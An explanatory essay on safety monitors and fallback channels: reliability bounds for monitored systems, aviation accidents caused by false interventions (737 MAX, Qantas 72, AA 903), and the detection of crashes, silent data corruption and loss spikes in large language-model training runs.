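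Littlewood and Rushby reach a similar result for two protection channels that can each shut down a plant, as at Sizewell B. They combine all doubts shared by the two channels into one probability, $C$, and set it at $10^{-5}$ per demand because British nuclear guidance accepts no lower figure for common-cause faults. If the complex channel has a $10^{-3}$ probability of failing and the simple channel has a $10^{-2}$ probability of being imperfect, the system fails on at most about two demands in 100,000. In his 2011 slides, *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby lowers the simple channel's probability of imperfection to $10^{-3}$ and gets 1.1 in 100,000.

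Littlewood and Rushby are more optimistic about monitors than about paired channels. A monitor checks a safety property directly, while the main controller follows detailed operating requirements, so they think a shared misunderstanding is less likely and expect good design to make $M_1$ small. The A340 that ran short of fuel is a counterexample, because its fuel computers and warning logic relied on the same wrong assumption. Littlewood and Rushby reply that the design was unsuitable. That is true, but an assessor could have included the flaw in $M_1$ only by noticing it before the flight.

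### The cost of false interventions

Only the monitor causes false interventions, so a reliable main controller does not reduce them. If $M_2 = 10^{-7}$, $F_{B2} = 10^{-3}$ and $P_{B2} = 10^{-3}$, the bound on their rate is $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, ten times the rate of missed failures.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs. Suppose a missed failure costs \$100 million and a false intervention costs \$1 million. The monitor cuts the expected cost of missed failures from \$1,010 to \$11 an hour, and its false interventions add \$1.10 an hour.

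Now suppose the designers cannot argue that the monitor is probably free of this kind of fault, so they set $P_{B2} = 1$, and suppose the monitor intervenes falsely once in 1,000 hours. False interventions then cost \$1,000 an hour, slightly more than the \$999 that the monitor saves. So a monitor that almost never misses a failure can be worse than no monitor, even when a false intervention costs only a hundredth as much as a missed failure.

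Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a modest claim of perfection is enough for missed failures, but that false interventions need either a much stronger claim, such as $P_{B2} = 10^{-6}$, or a response that does little harm when triggered by mistake. If long tests without a false alarm support $F_{B2} = 10^{-3}$, then $P_{B2}$ can be about $10^{-3}$. A mistaken warning to the crew also does far less harm than a mistaken automatic shutdown, so designers can often reduce $c_2$ more easily than $P_{B2}$.

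### How far testing can go

The main controller's failure rate is the easiest of these quantities to measure. For small $p$, the last section's formula for failure-free tests reduces to a simple rule, because $(1-p)^n$ is about $e^{-np}$ and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is no higher than $p$, the number of failure-free trials that engineers need is

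$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The same rule works for hours of operation if failures arrive at a steady rate:

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| $10^{-7}$ per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| $10^{-9}$ per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Aviation authorities require the last rate for failures that could destroy an airliner. Testing can support a claim of $10^{-5}$ for the main controller. It generally can't support the $10^{-7}$ for shared mechanisms, even though that figure contributes most to the total, so the $10^{-7}$ has to rest on analysis of the design.

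Even these figures assume ideal tests, in which the inputs are as varied as in real use, the test equipment detects every failure, and the software stays exactly the same throughout. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, warns against relaxing these conditions slightly in return for slightly less confidence. Software contains many sharp decision points, so a small change in inputs can produce a large change in behaviour.

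Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approach the question through an observer who starts with no opinion about the software. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, this observer should think the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A thousand hours without a failure justify only a 50% chance that the next thousand will also be free of failures. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants a 50% chance of a million hours without a failure, must have been nearly convinced before the test that the system would run that long.

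Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the limit, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the rest rarely cause failures, so they take a long time to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs to the reliability that aircraft need. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed in each program would have taken tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

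Engineers also cannot test for independence at these levels. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and failures coincide once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no coincident failures. Engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would calculate a system failure rate of $3 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can disprove independence in fairly unreliable programs, but they cannot confirm it in very reliable ones.

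Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can now simulate far more operation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short article looking back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has moved the limits. Doubts about the test equipment then matter more, because a billion simulated hours prove little if the simulator is wrong.

### Can anyone know the probability of imperfection?

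Most of the benefit in the worked example depends on $P_{B1}$, which nobody can measure because a particular monitor either has a fault or does not. One observed failure would prove the monitor imperfect, but no amount of operation without failure could distinguish a probability of imperfection of $10^{-3}$ from one of $10^{-2}$. The objection is that the formula multiplies a made-up number by one that engineers measured.

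Littlewood and Rushby reply that $P_{B1}$ does refer to something in the world. It is the proportion of faulty monitors among all those that comparable teams might have built for the same problem with the same methods. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, describe this as drawing a ball from an urn full of programs, and the next input to the main channel as a ball from a second urn. They concede that this is a thought experiment, since engineers can draw thousands of inputs but draw only one program.

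A more practical defence is that certification already depends on this judgement without stating it. Reviews, proofs and prescribed development methods all aim to show that software has no faults. They provide no direct evidence that it fails at a particular rate above zero, yet standards link them to such rates. In his slides, Rushby gives two possible explanations for the safety record of airliner software, which at that time had caused incidents but no crashes, and he does not know which is right. The prescribed methods alone might deliver a probability of imperfection below $10^{-9}$. Alternatively, the true failure rate might be nearer $10^{-7}$, with the methods contributing $10^{-4}$ and the extensive testing, for which manufacturers take no formal credit, contributing $10^{-3}$.

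*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) suggests that probabilities between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ are credible for simple software with a formal proof. The probability isn't zero because the proof tool may have a bug, or the specification may be incomplete or wrong.

Littlewood's earlier work suggests that the lower end of that range is hard to justify from a track record alone. In 1993 he and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on all $n$ of its past projects. An observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success on the next project at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the chance that the next project fails is still one in twelve, and lowering it to one in 1,000 takes 998 successes in a row. An assessor who claims $P_{B1} = 10^{-3}$ after a dozen good projects must therefore be relying mainly on the strength of the proof.

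Records of how often properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false could help settle the matter, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects them. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed testing the theory by experiment. They noted that good safety-critical software reveals too few faults for anyone to judge a standard by counting them.

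Other work tries to make the method less dependent on exact beliefs. Littlewood and Povyakalo found a rule that needs no assumption about how an assessor's two beliefs are related. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor might be 95 percent sure that the main channel fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90 percent sure that the other channel's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000. The assessor can then be at least 85 percent sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The rule places no limit on how bad the system might be if that claim is false, and the assessor's doubt about the claim could be as high as 15 percent.

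A related difficulty is that successful tests may add nothing to confidence in perfection, because a tiny failure probability explains them just as well. Zhao and colleagues had shown in earlier research that, under the most pessimistic beliefs an assessor could reasonably hold, even an endless series of successes leaves that confidence unchanged. They therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability below some small number $\varepsilon$. For a reactor that needs its protection system about 100 times in 50 years, $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ gives a 99 percent chance of no failure in the plant's lifetime.

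Tests can support a claim of quasi-perfection, but it weakens the bound. A channel that can fail occasionally may do so on exactly the inputs that defeat the other one, so $\varepsilon$ enters as a sum:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon\,(1 - p_B) + p_A\, p_B$$

Here $p_A$ is the complex channel's failure probability and $p_B$ is the chance that the simple channel is not quasi-perfect. With $p_A = 10^{-3}$, $p_B = 10^{-2}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the total is about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, and nine-tenths of it comes from $\varepsilon$. Engineers would have to reduce $\varepsilon$ to about $10^{-5}$ to match $p_A p_B$, and demonstrating that by the $3/p$ rule takes 300,000 realistic demands without a failure.

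## How have safety layers themselves caused accidents?

A safety layer that intervenes wrongly can do more harm than the failure it was built to prevent. On the Boeing 737 MAX and a Qantas Airbus, automatic systems pushed the nose down because of false sensor readings. On an American Airlines Airbus, the readings were correct, but a monitor treated them as a fault and blanked the pilots' displays during a stall.

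All three cases involve the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled near a stall. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), explains that certification rules prohibited the controls from becoming lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like older 737s that pilots of those aircraft could fly it without simulator training. In manual flight with the flaps up, if the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

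MCAS was mainly a handling aid. But it had a monitor, a threshold and a limited automatic response, so it could fail in the same ways as a safety layer.

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its two sensors' readings about 21 degrees apart. MCAS acted on the false reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea. All 189 people aboard died, according to the ATSB, the Australian agency that helped read the flight recorders. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that on 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began to give false readings ten seconds after the nose lifted for take-off. The crash killed 157 people, according to Albright (2019).

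Boeing's 2012 design limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees per activation. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, to improve the aircraft's behaviour in slow stalls, and left it almost unchanged at high speed. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but this also reset MCAS. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Boeing had limited the size and frequency of the movements but not their total effect.

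The Lion Air captain kept the aircraft level for a while by almost fully correcting each stabiliser movement. When he handed over to the first officer, the stabiliser was 5.4 degrees from its nose-down stop. The next activation moved it 2.0 degrees closer, and the first officer's correction moved it back only 0.2. Without any correction, reaching the stop from 5.4 degrees away would have taken nine activations of 0.6 degrees, but only three of 2.5 degrees. The pull needed on the control column rose to 103 pounds, although certification rules allow at most 75, and only briefly.

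MCAS reset only when a pilot used the trim switches, so a small correction could be worse than none. KNKT lists not using the switches as one of three ways the crew could have recovered. Boeing had also disabled an older safeguard whenever MCAS was active. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but MCAS had to be able to move it while the pilot was pulling.

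Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated false activations during development, but considered them no worse than a single one because they assumed pilots would fully correct each movement before the next. Boeing rated a false activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", so it did not have to carry out the formal failure analyses that, in KNKT's view, could have exposed the dependence on one sensor. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether Boeing tested the larger limit of 2.5 degrees. According to one passage, Boeing tried the full low-speed movement in a simulator and rated it minor, but according to the report's analysis, no simulator test reached 2.5 degrees. Either way, the tests left out the other effects of a false sensor reading, such as a shaking control column and conflicting airspeeds.

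The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds to work out what was happening, then cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and flew on to Jakarta. They had no description of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals.

Checking a second sensor would probably have prevented both crashes. Two sensors can't show which of them is wrong, but MCAS could have stayed off whenever they disagreed. Boeing had specified a cockpit alert for disagreements of 10 degrees or more, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about a fifth of airlines had bought.

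A limit on the total movement would have helped even when one sensor gave false readings, because Boeing had judged that pilots could counter a single activation with the control column alone. After the Indonesian report, Boeing said it had changed how the aircraft uses its angle-of-attack sensors and improved the manuals and training (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019).

### Qantas Flight 72

The Airbus A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, each with its own data unit, and its computers compare the readings. One A330 still had an accident on 7 October 2008. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reconstructs it to the second.

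Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one data unit began sending brief false values, or *spikes*. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected, and the crew began receiving stall and overspeed warnings, most of them false. Two minutes after the first spikes, the flight-control computers pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It dropped 690 feet before returning to its altitude. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.

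The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. More than 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts undone. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

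The computers had been responding to a stall that did not exist. Their *envelope protection* lowers the nose if the angle of attack becomes dangerously high, and a filter was supposed to keep false readings out of it. The filter worked as follows:

1. Normally, the computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2.
2. If either strayed too far from the middle value of all three, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
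3. If the stray reading lasted more than one second, they rejected that data unit for the rest of the flight.
4. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next readings from sensors 1 and 2 without comparing them with the third.

The filter could handle a single spike, a sudden lasting change or a steady drift. But if one spike started the 1.2-second hold and another was present when the hold ended, the second spike passed through the filter. On Flight 72, the false reading of 50.6 degrees and the true reading of 2.3 degrees averaged about 26. Two protective functions responded, one moving the elevators (the hinged surfaces that pitch the aircraft) by 4 degrees and the other by 6. An average above 30 degrees would have switched off the function that added the 4 degrees, so a larger error would have done less harm.

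Most of the aircraft's other measurements went through a simpler filter that used the middle of the three values. Airbus avoided this for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right-hand side. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, which makes the middle value wrong even when the left sensor is correct. On a test flight in December 1991, an earlier filter had rejected the correct sensor for this reason. Airbus added the 1.2-second hold as part of the redesign, but this change made it possible for false data to get through.

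When Airbus repeated its safety assessment after the redesign, it identified the dangerous outcome, a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract. But the only cause it found was two data units failing together. The data unit's manufacturer had not foreseen repeated spikes either.

Redundant computers could not prevent the accident because the primary computers all used the same filter. Each had a command lane and a monitor lane, which separate teams had programmed from one specification. The lanes sampled the sensors at slightly different moments, so their outputs eventually diverged during the first pitch-down, and control of the elevators switched to another computer. That computer then produced the same error. Littlewood and Rushby cite the accident as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

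Better input checks would have prevented the harm. The ATSB suggests limiting how fast each reading may change, rejecting values outside a plausible range, or comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. Airbus's new filter has no 1.2-second hold and permanently rejects a sensor whose readings keep oscillating.

A slower response would also have helped. Below 500 feet, the 4-degree function acted only after two seconds of high readings, so a series of spikes could not trigger it. The same delay at cruising altitude should have removed its part of the first pitch-down, although the function would also respond later to a real stall.

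### American Airlines Flight 903

On 12 May 1997, the crew of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 bound for Miami, let the airspeed fall too low as they levelled off, and the aircraft stalled. Its monitor did not start the emergency. The NTSB (1997), the US accident investigators, gave the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and their poor stall recovery as the probable cause. At 16,000 feet the aircraft rolled steeply left and right while the rudder swung back and forth, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004). FlightGlobal reports that the oscillations lasted about 34 seconds.

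During the recovery, the pilots' main displays went blank. These displays show airspeed, altitude and attitude (which way up the aircraft is). Littlewood and Rushby trace the blanking to a monitor on a data bus, the shared wiring that carries measurements between the aircraft's computers. The monitor was designed to detect bus faults by checking whether the data were physically plausible, and it treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as impossible. The stalled aircraft was rolling faster than that, so the monitor reported a bus fault. This triggered an automatic reset, and the displays went blank while the bus restarted.

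According to an NTSB letter, the aircraft recovered with minor damage, and one passenger was seriously injured. The pilots lost their main instruments when they most needed them, but nobody can tell how much of the damage or injury the blank displays caused.

The monitor worked as its designers had specified, so even a "perfect" monitor, in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, would have raised the same alarm. They conclude that the property it checked was a poor sign of the fault, since a seemingly impossible roll rate may come from a broken bus or from a working bus on an aircraft that is out of control.

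An airliner never rolls at 40 degrees per second in ordinary flight, so this kind of false alarm could occur only in a violent upset, when a reset does the most damage. An estimate that assumed average flight conditions would have put the harm from a false intervention far too low.

The same aircraft's rudder limiter also failed during the upset. The limiter reduces how far the rudder can move as the aircraft speeds up, from 30 degrees at 165 knots to 9.3 degrees at 250. When the NTSB re-examined the flight after a later A300 crash, it found that the limiter could keep up only with moderate changes in speed. During the upset, the airspeed rose quickly, the pilots apparently pressed hard on the pedals, and the rudder moved beyond its limit. Like the bus monitor, which had intervened falsely, the limiter relied on assumptions that held in normal flight but not in an upset.

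Littlewood and Rushby would monitor something closer to the fault. The sender could attach a *checksum*, a number calculated from the data, which the receiver recalculates. A mismatch would mean that the data changed on the way, whether or not the values look strange. They also suggest a fault-tolerant bus, or combining several sensors to check whether a surprising value is real. They doubt that a simple monitor with an automatic reset was suitable here.

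The crew would also have kept some instruments if the monitor had only marked the roll data as doubtful, or if the system had reset one pilot's display at a time. But a real bus fault could then have left false data on a display for longer.

### The case for the defence

These accidents don't show that the aircraft would have been safer without protection. According to the ATSB, Flight 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340 in which false data from one unit made the computers push the nose down. That is roughly $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, within the range of $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-7}$ that the certification guidance allowed for a "hazardous" event, one that might seriously injure or kill a few of those aboard.

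The old filter also stopped almost all the false readings it received, including all but a few of the many spikes from Flight 72's data unit. In 2006 the same unit had produced false stall warnings for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path. The ATSB thinks it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft, partly because the protective functions were restricted or unavailable near the ground.

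If a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death and minor injuries are ignored, the harm on Flight 72 equals 1.2 deaths. A crash would have killed all 315 people aboard, so by this measure preventing one such crash would outweigh about 260 accidents like Flight 72. At a rate of one such accident per 28 million flight hours, the protection is worth having if it prevents at least one crash in roughly seven billion flight hours.

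A single event is weak evidence for a rate. A true rate nearly five times higher would be outside the permitted range, but would still have a 5 percent chance of producing no more than one event in that time. The protection would still be worthwhile if it prevented one crash in about 1.5 billion hours.

The crashes that envelope protection prevents are harder to count, because a stall that never happens leaves nothing to investigate. The protection is meant to help crews like that of Flight 903, who let their speed fall without noticing. Airbus told the ATSB that aircraft such as the A320, A330 and A340 have a lower accident rate than earlier generations, but newer aircraft also differ in many other ways. Auto GCAS has the clearest record, with at least 13 pilots saved, because investigators can examine recordings of it pulling fighters out of dives.

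By the same calculation, the original MCAS did more harm than good. Its false interventions contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. It kept the controls from becoming lighter in a part of the flight range that airliners rarely enter, and the day before the first crash, a Lion Air crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely without MCAS. Boeing let a single sensor trigger the system, even though a false activation could destroy the aircraft and a missed one would usually have done little harm.

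## What goes wrong in long training runs, and what watches them?

A program that monitors a training run has to look for several kinds of failure, some of which don't show up on any chart. A machine can crash, which stops the run at once. A chip can return a wrong number without raising an error (*silent data corruption*). The loss can jump far above its recent level (a *loss spike*). The model can also get worse at something useful while its loss looks normal.

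| Failure | How it shows | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or hang | An error message, or no progress | Replace the machine if necessary and restart |
| Silent data corruption | Often nothing, sometimes a spike or an invalid number | Find the faulty machine and roll back |
| Loss spike | A jump on the loss chart | Wait, restart or roll back |
| Slow degradation | Separate tests of the model, if anyone runs them | A person changes the settings or the data |

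### Crashes and hangs

Most interruptions to training runs come with an explicit error. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted the incidents in 778,135 training jobs on the company's clusters over three months. Of these incidents, 72 percent were explicit failures, with an error message or exit code that pointed to the cause. In another 17 percent, engineers stopped a job on purpose to change its code or data. In the remaining 11 percent, the job hung, slowed down or produced an invalid number with no clear indication of the cause.

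An explicit failure takes about a minute to detect and two to 15 minutes to trace. A hang takes longer to detect because a stuck job writes nothing to its logs until a timeout expires, typically after 30 or 60 minutes. One hang took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. Engineers can also infer little about the cause from the hang itself. Of 26 hangs in one month on ByteDance's larger jobs, 21 came from the hardware or its supporting software and five from the engineers' own code.

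ByteDance's answer is ByteRobust, a system whose controller runs outside the training job and receives reports from a small program on each machine. It tries cheap remedies first:

1. If a live check points to a particular machine, it replaces that machine with a standby and restarts.
2. If the cause is unclear, it pauses the job and runs diagnostic tests.
3. If every test passes, it assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts on the same machines.
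4. If the job fails again, it undoes recent changes to the code.
5. If that fails too, it reruns a reduced version of the job on small groups of machines to find the faulty one.

Across 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 graphics chips (GPUs), 33 percent of failures were resolved by replacing a machine after a live check, 23 percent by retrying, and 9 percent by undoing code changes. Only about 1 percent needed the group reruns. On one three-month job, training made progress up to 97 percent of the time.

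ByteRobust often removes healthy machines on purpose. When a job hangs, it may remove a group of eight machines even though only one or two are faulty, because thousands of others would sit idle while it identified the faulty ones. This is a false intervention of the kind Littlewood and Rushby find acceptable, since it does little harm. The diagnostics have also caused problems. One test unlocked the GPUs' clock frequency and left them running more slowly, which is a small failure of freedom from interference.

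Crashes become more frequent as jobs grow. Wan and colleagues cite Meta's figure of one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, cite a projection of one about every 14 minutes on 131,072 GPUs. At that rate, a recovery time of 88 seconds, which they measured on a much smaller cluster, would take up more than a tenth of the run. Their own system keeps the current weights in memory that survives a training process crash, so a replacement process can continue on the same GPUs without loading a checkpoint. It recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing systems they tested.

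Restarting from a checkpoint after a crash is close to a recovery function in the full sense. The fault lies outside the weights and the checkpoint predates it, so engineers have good reason to expect the resumed run to continue normally. They have less reason to expect this after the other failures in the table.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption disrupted Google's Gemini training every one to two weeks, and Meta reported six such disruptions in a 54-day run, according to Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. These figures include only the cases that somebody noticed.

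Altenbernd and colleagues tested the effects of unnoticed faults by flipping individual bits in a GPU's matrix multiplications while it trained small language models. A computer stores each number in these calculations as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the final loss, since they can multiply a value by an enormous factor. The effects of faults in the forward pass, where the network makes its predictions, mostly faded, but faults in the backward pass, where it computes the gradient, did much more damage because the optimiser uses the gradient to update the network's weights.

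Most training runs already have a simple protection against huge gradients. *Gradient clipping* measures the overall size of the gradient, its norm, and scales it down if the norm exceeds a limit $\tau$:

$$\tilde g = g \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

When Altenbernd and colleagues switched gradient clipping off, one corrupted gradient could stop training. AdamW divides each update by a running average of squared gradients, and once that average became infinite, the updates fell to zero. With clipping on, training continued, but the loss still rose after faults.

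Clipping can also erase the whole gradient, because a fault that makes the norm infinite reduces the scaling factor to zero. The optimiser then updates the weights using only what it has stored from earlier gradients. In a large run, the GPUs combine their gradients before clipping, so one faulty GPU could wipe out a step's work by thousands of others. Altenbernd and colleagues point out this risk but tested only a single GPU.

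The researchers then built a detector that looks for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates, with jumps in the gradient norm as supporting evidence. When it triggers, the computer repeats the last step. A healthy GPU should get the same answer again, while one with an occasional fault probably won't. In runs of 10,000 steps with a fault about every 100 steps, the faults raised the smallest model's final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.50. The detector slowed training by about 1 percent. The experiment somewhat favored the remedy, since the researchers never injected a fault into a repeated step.

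Without the detector, each fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps. Nobody has shown that this figure holds for large runs, but if it did, Meta's six known incidents would have set training back by at most about 240 steps in total. In that case, rolling back thousands of steps after such a fault could waste more work than the fault itself. Operators would still need to find the faulty machine, because it may corrupt later steps too.

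Finding the faulty machine is hard. Nvidia's diagnostic tool detects only 70 percent of such faults in ByteDance's clusters, and engineers once needed more than eight hours of stress testing to identify the machines responsible. ByteRobust has a quicker method, which is to rerun the job on groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered from 0, is faulty. The system reruns the job on six groups of four consecutive machines, then regroups the machines by their remainder after division by six and reruns it on each new group. If machines 12 to 15 fail in the first round and machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fail in the second, the faulty machine is number 13, the only one in both groups. The method works only if the fault reappears in both rounds, and it assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is usually the case.

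The size of a disturbance in the loss also poorly predicts the harm. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, corrupted the outputs of different parts of two small language models. Faults in most parts caused large jumps in the loss that faded with further training. Faults in the *queries* and *keys*, the values a model uses to decide which earlier words matter to the current one, disturbed the loss only modestly at first but left it furthest from normal at the end. A supervisor that monitors only the loss would therefore tend to react to faults whose effects fade and miss those whose effects last. Xia and colleagues instead compute the queries and keys twice and compare the results. Their full set of protections slows training by 1.7 to 6.8 percent.

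### The K2-Horizon loss monitor

The most detailed public record of loss spikes in a large run comes from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the team trained six language models and releases their training logs. The flagship, the largest of the six, has 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for any one piece of text. Its main training took 450,000 steps in two phases, each with a different mixture of data.

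The run saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a separate program watched the loss. It worked as follows:

1. Every 30 minutes, it read the losses from the last 35 minutes.
2. It looked for ten consecutive steps in which every loss was above 0.97 and the largest was above 1.2.
3. If it found them, it relaunched the run from the last checkpoint at or before the first of those steps.
4. It also applied a looser test, with five steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, which only sent a notification.

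The monitor requires ten high steps in a row so that it doesn't react to isolated noise. The five minutes of overlap between readings presumably help it catch a spike that spans two readings. A spike that begins just after a reading can run for half an hour before the next reading. That delay would be unacceptable on an aircraft, but here it only wastes computing time, because a checkpoint from before the spike still exists.

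The thresholds are absolute values of the loss, so engineers must reset them whenever its normal range shifts. The flagship's loss averaged 0.88 at the end of phase 1, began phase 2 at 1.10 on the new data, and was still 0.98 at the end of phase 2. With the thresholds above, ordinary training in phase 2 would have met the 0.97 condition most of the time and constantly set off the notification. In phase 1, a slow rise from 0.88 to 0.94 would have triggered neither test.

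To count spikes in a way that doesn't depend on the level of the loss, the K2 Team used a score that compares each loss $y_t$ with its recent history:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\ \text{MAD}_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window of 1 percent of the run, and $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance from $m_t$, which measures normal variation. A spike episode starts when $z_t$ rises above 5 and ends when it has stayed below 2 for three steps. This score was used for analysis, while the monitor kept its fixed thresholds.

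In the table below, a rollback is any resume that went back more than 250 steps, whether the monitor or an engineer started it. Discarded spikes occurred in stretches of training that the team later abandoned by resuming from a checkpoint.

| Run | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
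| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| Flagship, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| Flagship, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

Most spikes pass on their own. The 3.7B run (3.7 billion weights) had 226 spikes and kept all but one. On the flagship, half of the phase 1 spikes that remain in the final run lasted four steps or fewer, too short for the ten-step test. A monitor that rolled back at every spike would therefore usually intervene needlessly, unless brief spikes do damage that nobody has measured. Altenbernd and colleagues cite earlier researchers who considered every bump in the loss harmful.

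The flagship was much less stable than most of the smaller models. The team rolled it back 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. In phase 1, 69 percent of its spikes were on branches the team later discarded, compared with 35 percent in phase 2. These shares overstate the number of separate problems, because a spike is counted again each time it recurs when the run replays the same steps.

The flagship model's deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps. At 33.6 million tokens (short pieces of text) per step, that is about 141 billion tokens, or 0.9 percent of its main training. The 7B model's deepest rollback discarded about 441 billion tokens, though a smaller model needs less compute to process each token.

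One rollback of this kind followed a loss spike in phase 1. At step 84,114 the loss began to climb from about 0.9 to 5.4, and it stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run continued to step 84,547 and then resumed from step 82,000. Under the monitor's rule, it would have resumed from the checkpoint at step 84,000, so an engineer probably decided to go further back. The loss did not spike when the run repeated the same steps.

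### Forty resumes from one checkpoint

Near the end of phase 1, going back to the nearest checkpoint stopped fixing loss spikes. Around step 199,555, the loss spiked to about 18, some twenty times its usual level, and the run resumed from step 199,500. The loss then spiked again at nearly the same step. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps.

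The run got past this point only after a rollback to step 196,000. New spikes then appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. At the last spike, the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times. It moved on after a rollback to step 200,000.

A resumed run starts from the same state and reads the same data, so it is likely to run into the same problem. The replays weren't identical, since one of the six attempts got past it. Small rounding differences can accumulate over thousands of steps, so a deeper rollback may have helped by letting the run reach the difficult stretch in a slightly different state. The K2 Team doesn't give a cause.

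A spike seems to need both a difficult batch and a model in a vulnerable state. The 3.7B and 36B models saw the same batches at every step, yet one had 226 spikes and the other 33, so the data alone can't explain them.

The K2 Team deliberately gave the monitor no rule against resuming repeatedly from the same checkpoint. When a run keeps failing at one step, an engineer can see that the checkpoint is suspect and decide how far back to go.

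There is a good argument for this choice. Nobody knows in advance how far back a rollback needs to go, and a program that kept going further back by itself could discard weeks of work. Each failed attempt near step 200,520 lost only about 20 steps, so forty of them replayed roughly 800 steps. Even with the time needed to reload the model after each failure, that is far less than the deepest rollback.

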